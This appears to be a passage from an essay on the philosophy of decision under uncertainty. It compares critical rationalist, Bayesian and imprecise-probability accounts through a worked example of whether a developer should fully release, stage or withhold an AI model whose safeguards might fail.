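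The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo makes a different objection in *Critical Rationalism and Its Failure to Withstand Critical Scrutiny* (2006). She points out that the best-tested claim may still be poorly tested. It may be the first that anyone proposed, or its rivals may have faced even weaker tests. She argues that passing a test makes a claim reasonable to believe only if the test would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were. Musgrave answers that an untested claim cannot be the best tested, and that a critical rationalist could simply adopt Mayo's account of what makes a test severe.

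That seems sensible, but it changes the position. Someone who says a test would probably have found a fault is claiming that the test is reliable. Mayo quotes an earlier paper in which Musgrave wrote that critical rationalists deny their process is reliable, because otherwise their opponents would accuse them of smuggling in induction.

Musgrave also says that critical rationalists need not consider rivals that nobody has thought of, because "You cannot believe an undreamt-of hypothesis." This is true of belief, but an attacker can still break a safeguard by a method the developer never thought of, and the developer will have to deal with the consequences.

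Musgrave also has to say why it is reasonable to believe what has best survived criticism. He answers that this principle has itself best survived criticism. He admits this is circular, and that someone could defend "believe anything said in a paper by Alan Musgrave" in the same way, by putting it in a paper by Alan Musgrave. But he thinks every general principle about reasonable belief has the same problem.

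Mayo disagrees. She imagines a directory of books in print with an instruction on its first page to accept whatever the directory lists. The instruction covers itself, but readers can check it in other ways, such as finding out how carefully the compilers consult publishers. A sloppy directory could have the same first page but would fail that check. A comparable check for critical rationalism would be whether plans that survived serious criticism have failed less often than plans that did not. Anyone can collect that evidence, but a developer that then trusted its next surviving plan because such plans had usually worked would be using induction.

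### Eliminating plans without supporting any

Miller avoids the dilemma by denying that survival counts in favour of a plan. *David Miller a racionalita bez „dobrých důvodů“* (Havlík, 2018) sets out three claims Miller makes about good reasons for a belief or an action: they do not exist, they would serve no purpose if they did, and people can think and act rationally without them so long as they have arguments. On this view, critics who have eliminated every plan but one have not thereby recommended the one that is left.

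However, critics need predictions to eliminate a plan, so Salmon's question arises again. The plan to publish a model's weights and recall them later fails only if people will copy the files and keep the copies. People have done so in the past, but that record is also consistent with the claim that from next week they will delete their copies on request. Miller would presumably reply that both claims are guesses, and that the criticism is sound if the guess behind it is true, whether or not anyone has a reason to believe it. That reply is consistent, but the board does not know which guess is true, and Miller gives it nothing that would count in favour of either.

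Havlík argues that if nothing could count in favor of one option over another, the choice would be random and hardly a decision. He doubts that Miller means this, and observes that the arguments people use in deciding function as reasons anyway. Schramm, in *Methodological Objectivism and Critical Rationalist 'Induction'*, concludes that critical rationalists either have no solution to the problem of induction or end up with a kind of inductivism. He treats Miller as an example of the first and contrasts him with Musgrave. Schramm's conclusion seems fair, because the closer a critical rationalist comes to telling the board what to expect, the more the advice depends on past performance.

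### What permission costs

Frederick thinks Popper contradicted himself by encouraging scientists to try to refute the best-tested theory while also saying that reason requires people to act on it. Galileo set out to build a telescope although the most advanced optical theory of the day, Kepler's, ruled one out. Frederick escapes Salmon's argument completely because he allows people to act either on the best-tested theory or against it, and does not claim that anyone should prefer that theory.

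Frederick's view creates a problem for an official who has to approve or refuse a model's release. Suppose the best-tested account of the model is that a known method of attack defeats its safeguards. On Frederick's view, the official could rationally refuse the release, but could also rationally approve it, since the account may be false. Either decision would also be rational if the tests had found nothing wrong. So the test results would never make a decision unreasonable. A developer could not appeal against a refusal by pointing to good results, and people harmed by an approved model could not complain that the official had ignored bad ones.

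Frederick was not writing about licensing. In his examples, Galileo and Edison were trying to make something new, and if they had failed, they would have borne most of the loss themselves. A release, by contrast, exposes people who have not agreed to take part. An official could add a moral rule against endangering them, but would have to predict who was in danger to apply it. Edison also challenged expert opinion on only one point, while presumably relying on many ordinary beliefs about glass and wire. People can act against one theory fairly safely if they trust others, but Frederick's permission does not specify which ones to trust.

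### Objective chances

In *Critical Rationalism and Decision Theory*, the economist Max Albert looks for a part of decision theory that a critical rationalist can accept. He starts from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1940s theory of choice with known probabilities. They proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions will choose as if maximising expected utility. Albert links this theory to the view, championed by Popper, that probabilities are propensities, meaning objective tendencies of a physical set-up to produce certain outcomes. A loaded die, for example, has a stronger tendency to show a six than a fair one.

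Albert suggests that people who believe in propensities would agree, at least in simple decision problems, that following von Neumann and Morgenstern is in their own interest. The corresponding claim for Bayesianism, whose probabilities are degrees of belief, seems false to him.

In the release example, the developer could treat p as an objective chance and conjecture that it is below 4.2%, the point at which full release stops being the best option. If the conjecture survived severe tests, the developer would choose full release without anyone having to say that the conjecture was justified or probable. Critics could also consider how bad a failure would be, which they cannot do just by sorting plans into refuted and unrefuted.

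Albert's restriction to simple problems matters, though. Anyone can throw a die again under nearly the same conditions, but a developer cannot release the same model a thousand times to the same world, and the chance of failure changes as attackers learn. Salmon's argument also applies to chances, because the developer's tests fit both the conjecture that p is and will remain below 4.2% and the conjecture that p will rise to 50% on the day of release.

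### Norton's case for induction

John Norton, a philosopher of science, argues that critical rationalists should stop trying to do without induction. In *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*, he credits Popper with rigour. Bertrand Russell and Hans Reichenbach also accepted Hume's criticism of induction but looked for ways to keep relying on inductive reasoning. Reichenbach compared scientists to a man who casts his net in an uncharted sea because he is certain to catch nothing otherwise. Popper drew the stricter conclusion that science has to do without induction. Norton thinks this was the best response available in the 1930s, but that it failed because scientists cannot work that way.

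Norton's main evidence is how scientists defend their results against opponents. His example is the assessment of nearly 2,400 pages that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published in 2021. The assessment gives the certainty of its findings, using "very likely" for a probability of 90–100% and "virtually certain" for 99–100%. It calls human influence on warming "unequivocal". The word "falsifiability" appears once, in a list. Norton sides with Salmon, and adds that the panel would find it hard to persuade governments to act on predictions if the best it could say was that nobody had refuted them yet.

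This shows that climate scientists use induction, but Hume asked what entitles people to use it. Norton answers that there is no universal rule of induction to justify, because each inductive inference depends on particular facts about its subject. Darwin was entitled to reason from the work of pigeon breeders to natural selection because animals inherit traits and nature, like a breeder, affects which animals survive. Scientists support these background facts with other evidence, which depends on further facts, in a large network. Norton argues in other work that this network contains no harmful circle or endless regress.

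Norton also finds induction in Popper's own method. Popper said that a passed test counts only if, without the theory, we would have expected a different result, so testers need an expectation before they begin. For example, nobody is impressed when a model refuses a crude request for bomb-making instructions, because they expect even weak safeguards to block it.

Norton's account gives the developer only limited help. The developer can learn something about ordinary use from three months of failed attacks only if some fact connects the two, such as that outsiders will use much the same methods as the testers. For routine matters the developer may well know such a fact, and then it has no reason to avoid induction. For rare and severe failures, usually nobody knows the connecting fact. Norton adds that scientists generally express the strength of evidence as a probability only when they have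 good statistical models. So even if he is right and Popper was wrong, the developer may still be unable to calculate its chance of disaster.

### Ties, weak objections and statistics

Someone who sided with Popper about induction would still meet three practical problems in choosing a plan.

Two plans may survive criticism equally well. Popper and Musgrave both recommend the theory that has best survived criticism, "if there is one", and neither says what to do if there is not. Popper and Watkins defend a rule that breaks a tie only when one plan, or the theory behind it, has passed harder tests. Frederick permits either choice, which gives the developer little help if the surviving plans are full release and holding. Albert's proposal would settle that choice only if the developer has a well-tested estimate of the chances.

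Criticisms also differ in force. One critic of staged release may object that identity checks will annoy customers, and another that a user may sell access to a criminal gang. The developer may be unable to answer either objection completely. If every unanswered objection refuted a plan, hardly any plan would survive, so somebody has to decide which objections matter. Mayo's account of severity helps when a developer replies that it looked for a fault and found none, because critics can ask how likely the search was to find it. Musgrave can borrow that account, but it provides no way to compare a frequent nuisance with an unlikely crime. Of the replies discussed here, only Albert's does, and only where the chances are known.

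Finally, statistical evidence often does not strictly refute a claim. Suppose a developer claims that a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests, and 2 out of 100 independent test requests get through. If the claim is true, two or more will get through about 26% of the time, so the result is unremarkable. The probability of 10 or more getting through would be less than one in ten million, but even that result would not logically contradict the claim, and neither would any other number.

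Mayo describes how statisticians deal with this by using the tests that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed. A statistician accepts or rejects a hypothesis by a rule, without giving the hypothesis a probability, and judges the rule by how often it leads to error. The developer might decide in advance to reject the 99% claim if 4 or more of the 100 requests get through. If the claim is true, this rule will wrongly reject it about 1.8% of the time. If the filter blocks only 95%, the rule will fail to reject the claim about 26% of the time. A developer that finds 26% too high can run more tests or set the limit below 4, though a lower limit would also reject more good filters.

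A critical rationalist can adopt such a rule and treat a rejected claim as refuted until someone shows otherwise. Together with Albert's objective chances, this closes the statistical gap for events that testers can produce many times, provided the test requests resemble those real users will send. It helps little with failures so rare that testers would probably never see them.

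## Why do Bayesians say that every choice needs probabilities?

A developer whose tests cannot reveal rare failures still has to release its model or hold it back. Bayesians say that either choice implies a judgment about how likely failure is, and that the developer would do better to state that judgment and examine it. In several of their arguments, they assume that people already have credences, or degrees of belief, and try to show that these should obey the rules of probability. In a more ambitious argument, they start only with people's choices and try to infer the credences from them.

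### Prices that guarantee a loss

Suppose a manager at the company will pay $0.30 for a ticket that pays $1 if the safeguards fail this year, and $0.80 for a ticket that pays $1 if they don't. If she buys both, she spends $1.10. Exactly one ticket will pay, so she is certain to lose $0.10. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. If she priced the tickets at $0.30 and $0.60 instead, a bookmaker could buy both from her for $0.90 and collect $1. She avoids a guaranteed loss only if her two prices add up to exactly $1.

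The English philosopher Frank Ramsey mentioned the idea in passing in the 1920s, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed it in 1937. The argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out in detail, has three premises:

1. Someone with a credence of q in a claim should be willing to buy or sell a 1-dollar bet on it for q dollars.
2. If her prices break the rules of probability, a bookmaker can find a set of bets at those prices that costs her money whatever happens.
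3. It is irrational to be open to a sure loss.

It follows that a rational person's credences obey the rules. The three rules are that no credence is below 0, that a logical truth has a credence of 1, and that if two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of their credences. The second premise is a mathematical theorem. In 1955 John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved its converse, that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss to someone whose prices obey the rules. Without the converse, obeying the rules might not protect someone from a guaranteed loss.

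The other premises are easier to doubt. The manager can refuse to bet. She may never meet a bookmaker who notices her mistake, and a bookmaker who took the wrong side of both bets would give her a sure gain. She may also have good reasons to set prices that differ from her beliefs. A mathematician asked to bet on an unproved theorem knows that it is either logically true or logically false, so the rules require a credence of 1 or 0, but a credence near 0.5 may fit her evidence much better.

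Ramsey and de Finetti saw the fault as a kind of inconsistency. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the bookmaker exists. The manager values the two tickets separately at a total of 1.10 dollars, although together they are worth exactly 1 dollar. A company can make the same mistake without gambling. One department might pay 300,000 dollars for insurance that pays a million if the safeguards fail, while another pays 800,000 for a contract worth a million if they hold.

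Masrani objects that Dutch book arguments apply to idealised rational agents, which psychologists have shown people are not. This objection is weak because the argument is about how people should set their prices, and a company that overpays loses money however common the mistake is. His objection in *The Credence Assumption* is stronger. The argument applies only after someone has attached numbers to her beliefs, so a manager who has no price for either ticket cannot have inconsistent prices.

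### Accuracy and Cox's theorem

In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce defended the same rules without mentioning money. He judged credences by how close they come to the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. One measure of inaccuracy squares each credence's distance from the truth and adds the squares. On this measure, the manager's credences of 0.30 in failure and 0.80 in no failure score 0.49 + 0.64 = 1.13 if the safeguards fail, and 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13 if they hold. Credences of 0.25 and 0.75 would score 1.125 and 0.125, so they are closer to the truth whichever happens. At least on suitable measures of inaccuracy, any credences that break the rules have an alternative that is closer to the truth whatever happens. Credences that obey the rules have no such alternative.

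The American physicist Richard Cox gave a different argument in 1946. As Masrani reports it, Cox's theorem rests on three assumptions. A person's belief in any claim is a single real number. Her belief that the claim is false depends only on her belief that it is true. Her belief that two claims are both true depends only on her belief in one of them and her belief in the other if the first is true. If all three assumptions hold, her numbers are probabilities or can be rescaled into probabilities.

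Masrani rejects the assumption that belief is a single number, which he calls the credence assumption. He quotes Kevin Van Horn, who wrote a guide to Cox's theorem and acknowledges that under this assumption, any two claims are either equally plausible or one is more plausible than the other. Masrani says that no law of nature forces anyone to accept this. That is true, but it is a weak objection, because people should avoid contradicting themselves even though no law of nature forces them to. A better objection is that Cox gave no argument for the assumption that would persuade someone who doubts it. Joyce's argument has the same limit, since a person with no credences has none that could be more accurate.

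### How Savage gets numbers from choices

The American statistician Leonard Savage tried to fill this gap in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He began with a person's preferences and showed how to find the probabilities in them. His decisions look like the table in the release example. There are states of the world that the person does not control, outcomes that she cares about, and acts, each of which leads to some outcome in every state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) goes through his axioms, of which these matter most here:

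- **Completeness.** Given any two acts, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If she likes staged release at least as much as full release, and full release at least as much as holding, then she likes staged release at least as much as holding.
- **The sure-thing principle.** If two acts have the same outcome in some states, she ignores those states when she compares the acts.
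- **Independence from the prize.** If she would rather stake a prize on one event than on another, she would do so whatever the prize was.

People who violate transitivity may keep paying to swap one plan for another they prefer until they are back at the first plan with less money. The sure-thing principle also sounds reasonable. Suppose two versions of staged release would both lose 80 if the safeguards failed, but if the safeguards held, one would gain 60 and the other 55. A developer that prefers the version that gains 60 should still prefer it if both would lose 500 after a failure instead of 80.

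Probabilities emerge from the manager's choices between bets. Suppose she must choose between winning a prize if the safeguards fail and winning the same prize if a fair coin lands heads five times in a row. If she bets on failure, she considers it more likely than five heads, which has a probability of 1/32, or about 3.1%. If she would rather bet on four heads than on failure, she puts the probability of failure below 1/16, or 6.25%. More elaborate bets on coins reduce the range further, and Savage's remaining axioms ensure that it narrows to a single number.

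Savage proved that if someone's preferences satisfy all his axioms, we can assign probabilities and utilities so that she always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. Only one set of probabilities works, and only one set of utilities once we choose a zero and a unit. Her preferences are therefore those of someone who calculates with these numbers, but she need not have them in her head or calculate anything. The proof does not show that people's actual preferences satisfy the axioms.

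Savage's axioms require preferences over every way of matching outcomes to states, including acts that nobody could choose. One such act leads to "everybody uses the model and nobody gets past its safeguards" in the state where the safeguards fail. It is hard to see why a sensible board should have preferences about an act like that.

The states also have to be independent of what the person does. "The safeguards fail this year" does not qualify, because full release would attract more attackers, making failure more likely. The developer could instead use "the safeguards have a flaw that a determined attacker would find". Similarly, a smoker deciding whether to quit would have to consider how her body reacts to smoke, not how long she will live. But to choose suitable states, the developer must already have beliefs about what its actions make more likely, and Savage was trying to infer such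 beliefs from preferences.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided both problems in a theory he published in 1965. But in his theory, the same preferences can fit two sets of probabilities that disagree even about which of two events is more likely. So a person's choices determine her probabilities only under something like Savage's stronger assumptions.

### What choosing staged release implies

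In the release example, full release has the higher expected utility when p, the chance of failure, is below 1/24, or about 4.2%. A Bayesian may therefore tell a developer that chose staged release over full release that it must think the chance of failure is at least about 4.2%. This follows only if the developer maximises expected utility and accepts the payoffs in the table.

Suppose an observer can see the choice but does not know how much the developer thinks it would lose if full release failed. If that loss is L and the other payoffs stay the same, staged release is better when p is above 40/(L − 40). With a loss of 1,000 the threshold is 1/24, as before, but a developer that put the loss at 5,000 would choose staged release even if it thought p was only 1%. The observer can therefore infer which combinations of p and L fit the choice, but needs more information to separate the two.

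The developer may also not maximise expected utility. The best-known evidence that reasonable people don't always do so comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, who described a pair of choices in the 1950s. In the following version, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets at random:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| B | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
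| C | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| D | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer B to A, because B pays for certain, but prefer C to D, because both are risky and C has the larger prize. These preferences break the sure-thing principle. A and B have the same outcome for tickets 35 to 100, and so do C and D. On the other tickets, the choice between A and B is the same as the choice between C and D.

People who choose B and C in Allais's example know the probabilities and use them, but not in the way expected utility requires. The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory in which people keep their credences but may give bad outcomes more weight than expected utility allows. For example, a cautious person might square the probability of the better outcome, so that a 90% chance of success counts as 81%. In the release example, she would switch from full to staged release at a failure probability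 of about 2.1%. An observer who assumed she was maximizing expected utility could therefore wrongly infer from a staged release that she thought p was above 4.2%.

Defenders of expected utility can say that winning nothing is worse when you have given up a guaranteed $2,400, because you will regret it. If we describe the outcomes this way, B and C no longer conflict with the theory. But if people can always redescribe the outcomes to fit the theory, it rules out no choices, and then we can infer little about anyone's probabilities from their choices.

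Bayesians can still use the 4.2% figure to catch inconsistencies before a release. If a developer accepts the payoffs, says it maximises expected utility and puts p at 1%, but chooses staged release, it has made a mistake somewhere. It may have understated its doubts about the safeguards or how much harm it fears from a failure.

### The president and the alien craft

Scott Alexander argues more simply, through a story about a president and an alien craft, that anyone who acts has already judged what is likely. Masrani's long quotation from the story shows that Alexander wrote it against people who refuse to use probabilities without a well-defined model. When advisers ask whether to send a team of linguists, or whether to stop Israel from firing a missile at the craft, the president answers that he has no model and cannot know. A real president would act on a judgment of what is likely,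 for example by alerting the army but leaving the banana plantations alone.

Masrani agrees that the president would act, but thinks he would choose a response by criticising the options with his advisers. He might then alert the military and decide to call the Israelis only if the situation got worse. This account is believable, and it answers Alexander's suggestion that a president without probabilities would be paralysed. But the president still has to judge likelihood, at least to dismiss the banana plan.

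Alexander's conclusion that the president must think an attack more likely than a request for bananas does not quite follow either. The president might think the request twice as likely and still alert only the army, because a surprise attack could kill millions and a surprise request for bananas would do little harm. His choice shows that he thinks an attack is likely enough, given how bad it would be, to justify an alert. To learn which event he thinks is more likely, we would have to keep the stakes equal, as Savage did by using the same prize for both bets.

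So Alexander establishes that the president relies on some rough judgement of likelihood, and Masrani establishes that he can reach a decision without a number. To turn that judgement into a number, the president would have to say whether an attack is more likely than five heads in a row, than six, and so on, and he may have no answer.

### Must people be able to compare everything?

Savage requires an answer to every such question because completeness is one of his axioms. Whether that axiom is reasonable depends on what a preference is. Some economists define a person's preferences as whatever she chooses or would choose. Completeness then follows, since someone who has to choose will choose something. But on this definition, a board that tosses a coin between two plans counts as preferring whichever plan wins the toss.

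Most philosophers instead treat a preference as a judgement that one option is better. Many of them think that rationality constrains the judgements people make but doesn't require them to compare every pair of options. Suppose the board cannot decide between a plan that protects users' privacy better and one that catches more misuse. If it thought the plans exactly equal, making either one slightly cheaper would settle the matter. If the board would still be undecided, it has no view about which plan is better, rather than the view that they are equally good.

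Jeffrey suggested a weaker requirement, which most decision theorists accept. People may leave some comparisons open as long as they could complete them without breaking the other axioms. There are usually many ways to complete them, which may give different probabilities. Suppose we know only that a developer maximises expected utility with the payoffs in the release example and prefers staged release to the other two options. Any p between 4.2% and 42.9% would fit. Because preferences may fix only a range, some theorists represent beliefs by a set of probabilities instead of a single one.

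### Deciding how to decide

Masrani also argues that nobody can make every decision by maximising expected utility. Before the developer can calculate expected utility, it has to decide which options to list, which probabilities to use and how to value the outcomes. If it made those decisions the same way, it would need further options, probabilities and values, and so on without end.

Masrani's correspondent, Mauricio, replied that people may be born with some starting values, credences and ways of updating them. Masrani agreed that evolution could stop the regress in this way, but said that people would then be using something besides expected utility. He also admitted that his own procedure has an infinite regress, since people can criticise every criticism. The regress is therefore no reason to prefer criticism to probabilities.

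The regress does not damage Savage's theorem either, because the theorem gives conditions for consistent preferences, not a method for forming them. Whether a board reaches its preferences by argument or by habit, they either satisfy the axioms or don't. But if the theorem is only a test of finished preferences, it is little help to a board that is still forming them.

### Consistent and wrong

The developer could give failure a credence of 0.0001 and success 0.9999. Nobody could make a Dutch book against it, and no other credences would be more accurate in both cases. It would choose full release for a consistent reason, but the choice would be reckless if testers had broken the safeguards the day before. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, decision theory deals with how a person's attitudes fit together and sets aside whether her beliefs are reasonable.

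Masrani takes his example of a poorly supported number from the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord started from the overall view of experts that AI had something like a one in two chance of outperforming humans at almost every task within the coming century. Masrani imagines another expert replying that the chance is 0.00001%, and says that both can defend their numbers in the same way. He is right that a number alone is not an argument, and the rules of probability cannot settle which expert to believe. But he concludes too quickly that the numbers are equally worthless, because people can ask each expert for reasons and check how well each has forecast other events.

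Savage's table also includes only the states that somebody has thought of. Bayesians can add a state for "something we haven't thought of" and give it a probability, though they have little evidence for choosing the number. They disagree about what to do when someone discovers a new possibility. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø propose that people keep the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities. If the developer gave success 90% and a known kind of failure 10%, and then gave 20% to a newly discovered kind, the old figures would become 72% and 8%. Several philosophers criticise this rule, and it looks doubtful here, because a company that has overlooked one hole in its defences has some reason to think the rest are weaker than it believed.

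### Does evidence support what has not happened yet?

Bayesians expect evidence to correct bad starting credences. They replace the old probability of a hypothesis h with its probability given the evidence e, which by Bayes's theorem is P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e). If h implies e, then P(e | h) is 1, and the probability of h rises unless e was already certain.

Suppose the developer considers three hypotheses about its safeguards before its own staff test them:

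| Hypothesis | Before the tests | Chance of passing | After passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong against everyone | 40% | 100% | 66.7% |
| Strong only against the developer's own testers | 10% | 100% | 16.7% |
| Weak against everyone | 50% | 20% | 16.7% |

The overall chance of passing is 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and dividing 0.4 by 0.6 gives the 66.7% in the first row. If outsiders are sure to break any safeguards that aren't strong against everyone, passing lowers the probability of failure after release from 60% to 33.3%. The developer should hold the model if that probability is 60% and choose staged release if it is 33.3%.

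Popper saw a serious problem in figures like these. The first two hypotheses both implied that the tests would find nothing, so when the tests found nothing, the first was still exactly four times as probable as the second. Masrani (2021), in *Proof of the impossibility of probabilistic induction*, makes the same point with "all swans are white" and "all swans are violet except in Austria, where they are white". Seeing white swans in Austria raises the probability of both hypotheses but does not change their ratio. Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, quote Popper calling this result "shattering". Popper also applied the result to Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravitation, which he said fitted the evidence of 1917 equally well.

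The result is correct, and it means that Bayes's theorem does not solve Hume's problem. Whether the developer expects its test results to carry over to outsiders depends on the credences it started with. But Masrani goes too far in concluding that probabilistic induction is impossible. The tests changed what the developer should do, because they counted against the third hypothesis. However many tests the safeguards pass, though, the probability of failure will never fall below 20%, because the second hypothesis will always be a quarter as probable as the first. Full release needs a probability below 4.2%, so the developer cannot justify it until outsiders have attacked the safeguards, which would help distinguish between the two hypotheses.

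Popper and Miller (1983), in *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability*, made a subtler argument, which they described as "pretty". They divided a hypothesis into two parts, "h or e" and "h or not e", which together are equivalent to h. The part "h or e" follows from the evidence by deduction. They took "h or not e" to be the part that goes beyond the evidence, because it is the least that someone has to add to e to get h. The rise in the probability of h is the sum of the changes in the two parts:

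P(h | e) − P(h) = [1 − P(h or e)] − [1 − P(e)] × [1 − P(h | e)]

The first term is always zero or positive, and the second, including its minus sign, is always zero or negative. Let h be "strong against everyone" and e be the passed tests. The probability of h rises by 26.7 percentage points, the sum of a 40-point gain for "h or e" and a 13.3-point loss for "h or not e". The probability of "h or not e" falls because, before the tests, it could have been true if the safeguards failed them, and passing removes that possibility. Popper and Miller concluded that evidence always counts against the part of a hypothesis that goes beyond the evidence, and therefore that probabilistic support is never inductive.

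Popper and Miller's formula is right, and most of the later debate has been about how they divided the hypothesis. According to Intellectual Mathematics' *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction*, nearly all critics have rejected the claim that "h or not e" is the part of h that goes beyond e. Many things follow from e and "h or not e" together that follow from neither alone. One is "The safeguards will withstand outsiders next month", which goes beyond the test results, and its probability rises from 40% to 66.7% in the example. Popper and Miller challenged their critics to define the extra content better, but their own proof still depends on their definition.

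The division hardly matters to a board that has to choose, because expected utility depends on the probability of failure given everything the board knows. Popper and Miller do not deny that this probability has fallen from 60% to 33.3%, though they would deny that the fall is inductive.

A critical rationalist's better reason to distrust the 33.3% is that it depends on starting credences nobody has tested. Suppose a second developer swaps the first two credences, giving 10% to "strong against everyone" and 40% to "strong only against the developer's own testers". After the same tests, this developer puts the probability of failure at 83.3% and holds the model back, though both developers are consistent.

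## What can be chosen when no single probability can be defended?

Two developers who run the same tests can put the chance of failure at 33.3% and 83.3% without either making a mistake, because they started from different credences. If nobody can show which starting point is right, a board might decline to adopt either number, or any number in between. Savage's axioms rule this out, because anyone who satisfies them has a single probability for every event. But many thoughtful people break the axioms when they know little about the odds, and some theorists have proposed rules for choosing without a single probability.

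### Ellsberg's urn

The American economist Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), asked his readers to imagine an urn that holds 90 balls. Thirty are red. The other sixty are black or yellow, in unknown proportions. Someone will draw one ball at random, and its colour settles these bets:

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
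| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Ellsberg asked people to choose between bets I and II, and then between bets III and IV. Very often they chose I and IV, the bets with a known number of winning balls. Exactly 30 balls win in bet I and exactly 60 in bet IV, while the number could be anything from 0 to 60 in bet II and from 30 to 90 in bet III.

These choices break Savage's sure-thing principle. Bets I and II both pay nothing on yellow, and III and IV both pay $100 on yellow. If yellow is ignored, the choice between I and II is the same as the choice between III and IV, so someone who prefers I should also prefer III. No set of probabilities fits the choices either. Preferring I to II implies that red is more likely than black, but preferring IV to III implies that "black or yellow" is more likely than "red or yellow", and therefore that black is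 more likely than red. In Allais's lotteries people knew the probabilities, but here an observer cannot infer any from the choices.

Ellsberg gathered these answers informally, and the counts are less interesting than how people reacted when he showed them that their choices conflicted with the axioms. Some, including the economist Paul Samuelson, kept to the axioms. Others, including Savage himself, thought it over and kept their choices. Ellsberg wrote of Savage that he had "been reluctant to try him again". This doesn't show that the people who kept their choices were right. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who was also tempted to violate the axioms, thought people needed more practice in following them.

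Ellsberg also disagreed with Knight's claim that someone who doesn't know the mixture in an urn has to bet as if the chances were even. People who had no preference between red and black in such an urn still preferred to bet on an urn they knew held 50 of each, whichever colour they were betting on. They were troubled by how little they could trust their information about the odds, a problem Ellsberg called "ambiguity". Ambiguity can be high even when people have plenty of information, if it is unreliable or experts disagree. His examples include the results of research and development and the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent, and a developer releasing a new model faces both.

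### Using a set of probabilities

A credal set is a set of probability functions used when the evidence does not justify choosing a single one. For Ellsberg's urn, every function in the set gives red a probability of 1/3, but the probability of black varies from 0 to 2/3 across the set. The set holds more information than a separate range for each colour, because the probabilities of black and yellow add up to exactly 2/3 in every function.

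Supporters of credal sets think even a perfect reasoner may need them when the evidence doesn't support a precise probability. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, illustrates this view before arguing against it. In his example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Any precise probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems to go beyond the evidence, so someone might instead say "between 10% and 80%".

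In the release example, suppose the developer's advisers agree that the safeguards' chance of failing is between 1% and 10%, but can't agree on a narrower range. As that chance rises from 1% to 10%, the expected utility of full release falls from 89 to −10 and that of staged release from 58.6 to 46, while holding stays at 0. Maximizing expected utility doesn't settle the choice, because full release is best at 1% and staged release is best at 10%, so the developer needs a further rule.

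### Choosing by the worst expected result

One such rule is maxmin expected utility, under which the developer chooses the option whose lowest expected utility across the probabilities in the set is highest. The lowest expected utility is −10 for full release, 46 for staged release and 0 for holding, so the developer chooses staged release.

The rule also accounts for Ellsberg's bets. In the worst case, bet I is worth $33.33 on average and bet II nothing, while bet III is worth $33.33 and bet IV $66.67. Someone who follows the rule therefore chooses I and IV.

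Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave the rule a foundation like Savage's for expected utility. They kept his requirement that people be able to rank all their options, but weakened the consistency requirement that Ellsberg's subjects had violated. In their version, someone who prefers one option to another must still prefer it after both are mixed in the same proportion with a fixed prize. Her preference may change if the added prize is uncertain, because that prize might work as a hedge.

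They also assumed that people welcome hedges, meaning that someone who is indifferent between two options will find a chance mixture of them at least as good as either one. Suppose she is indifferent between betting on black and betting on yellow, and lets a fair coin choose the colour. Her probability of winning is then exactly 1/3, whatever the mix of black and yellow in the urn, although either bet alone might have had no chance of winning. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone who meets these conditions and a few routine ones chooses as if she had a credal set and ranked options by their lowest expected utility across that set. A board can't use their theorem, or Savage's, to work out which probabilities are reasonable.

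In the release example, both kinds of release get worse as the chance of failure rises, so the worst case is at the top of the range. If the top is 10%, a developer that follows maxmin will choose as a Bayesian who put the chance at 10% would. The developer has to defend an upper limit instead of a single probability, which is often easier. Staged release remains the choice for any upper limit between about 4.2% and 42.9%, so the advisers could be badly wrong about the 10% without affecting the decision. But an adviser who persuades the board that 45% is possible will get the model withheld, even if everyone thinks that figure is far-fetched.

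People who follow maxmin can also choose an option that isn't best under any probability they consider possible. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2003) describes an event with a probability between 25% and 75%. One option pays 1 if the event happens, another pays 1 if it doesn't, and a third always pays 0.4. The third has the best worst case, since the expected value of each of the others could be as low as 0.25. But at any probability, one of the first two has an expected value of at least 0.5. Someone who can't tell which one may understandably take the sure 0.4, but she does so knowing that it isn't the best option.

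### Keeping every option that might be best

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a rule, E-admissibility, that permits an option only if it has the highest expected utility under at least one probability in the set, so it excludes the sure 0.4. The statistician Peter Walley favoured a more lenient rule, maximality, which excludes an option only if a single alternative has a higher expected utility under every probability in the set. Maximality permits the sure 0.4, because neither of the other options beats it under every probability.

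The two rules agree on the release example. Full release is best if the chance of failure is between 1% and about 4.2%, and staged release is best between about 4.2% and 10%, so both are E-admissible. Both are also maximal, because full release is 30.4 units ahead of staged release at 1% and 56 behind at 10%. Holding is neither, because staged release beats it by at least 46 units throughout the range. The developer should therefore release the model, but neither rule decides between full and staged release.

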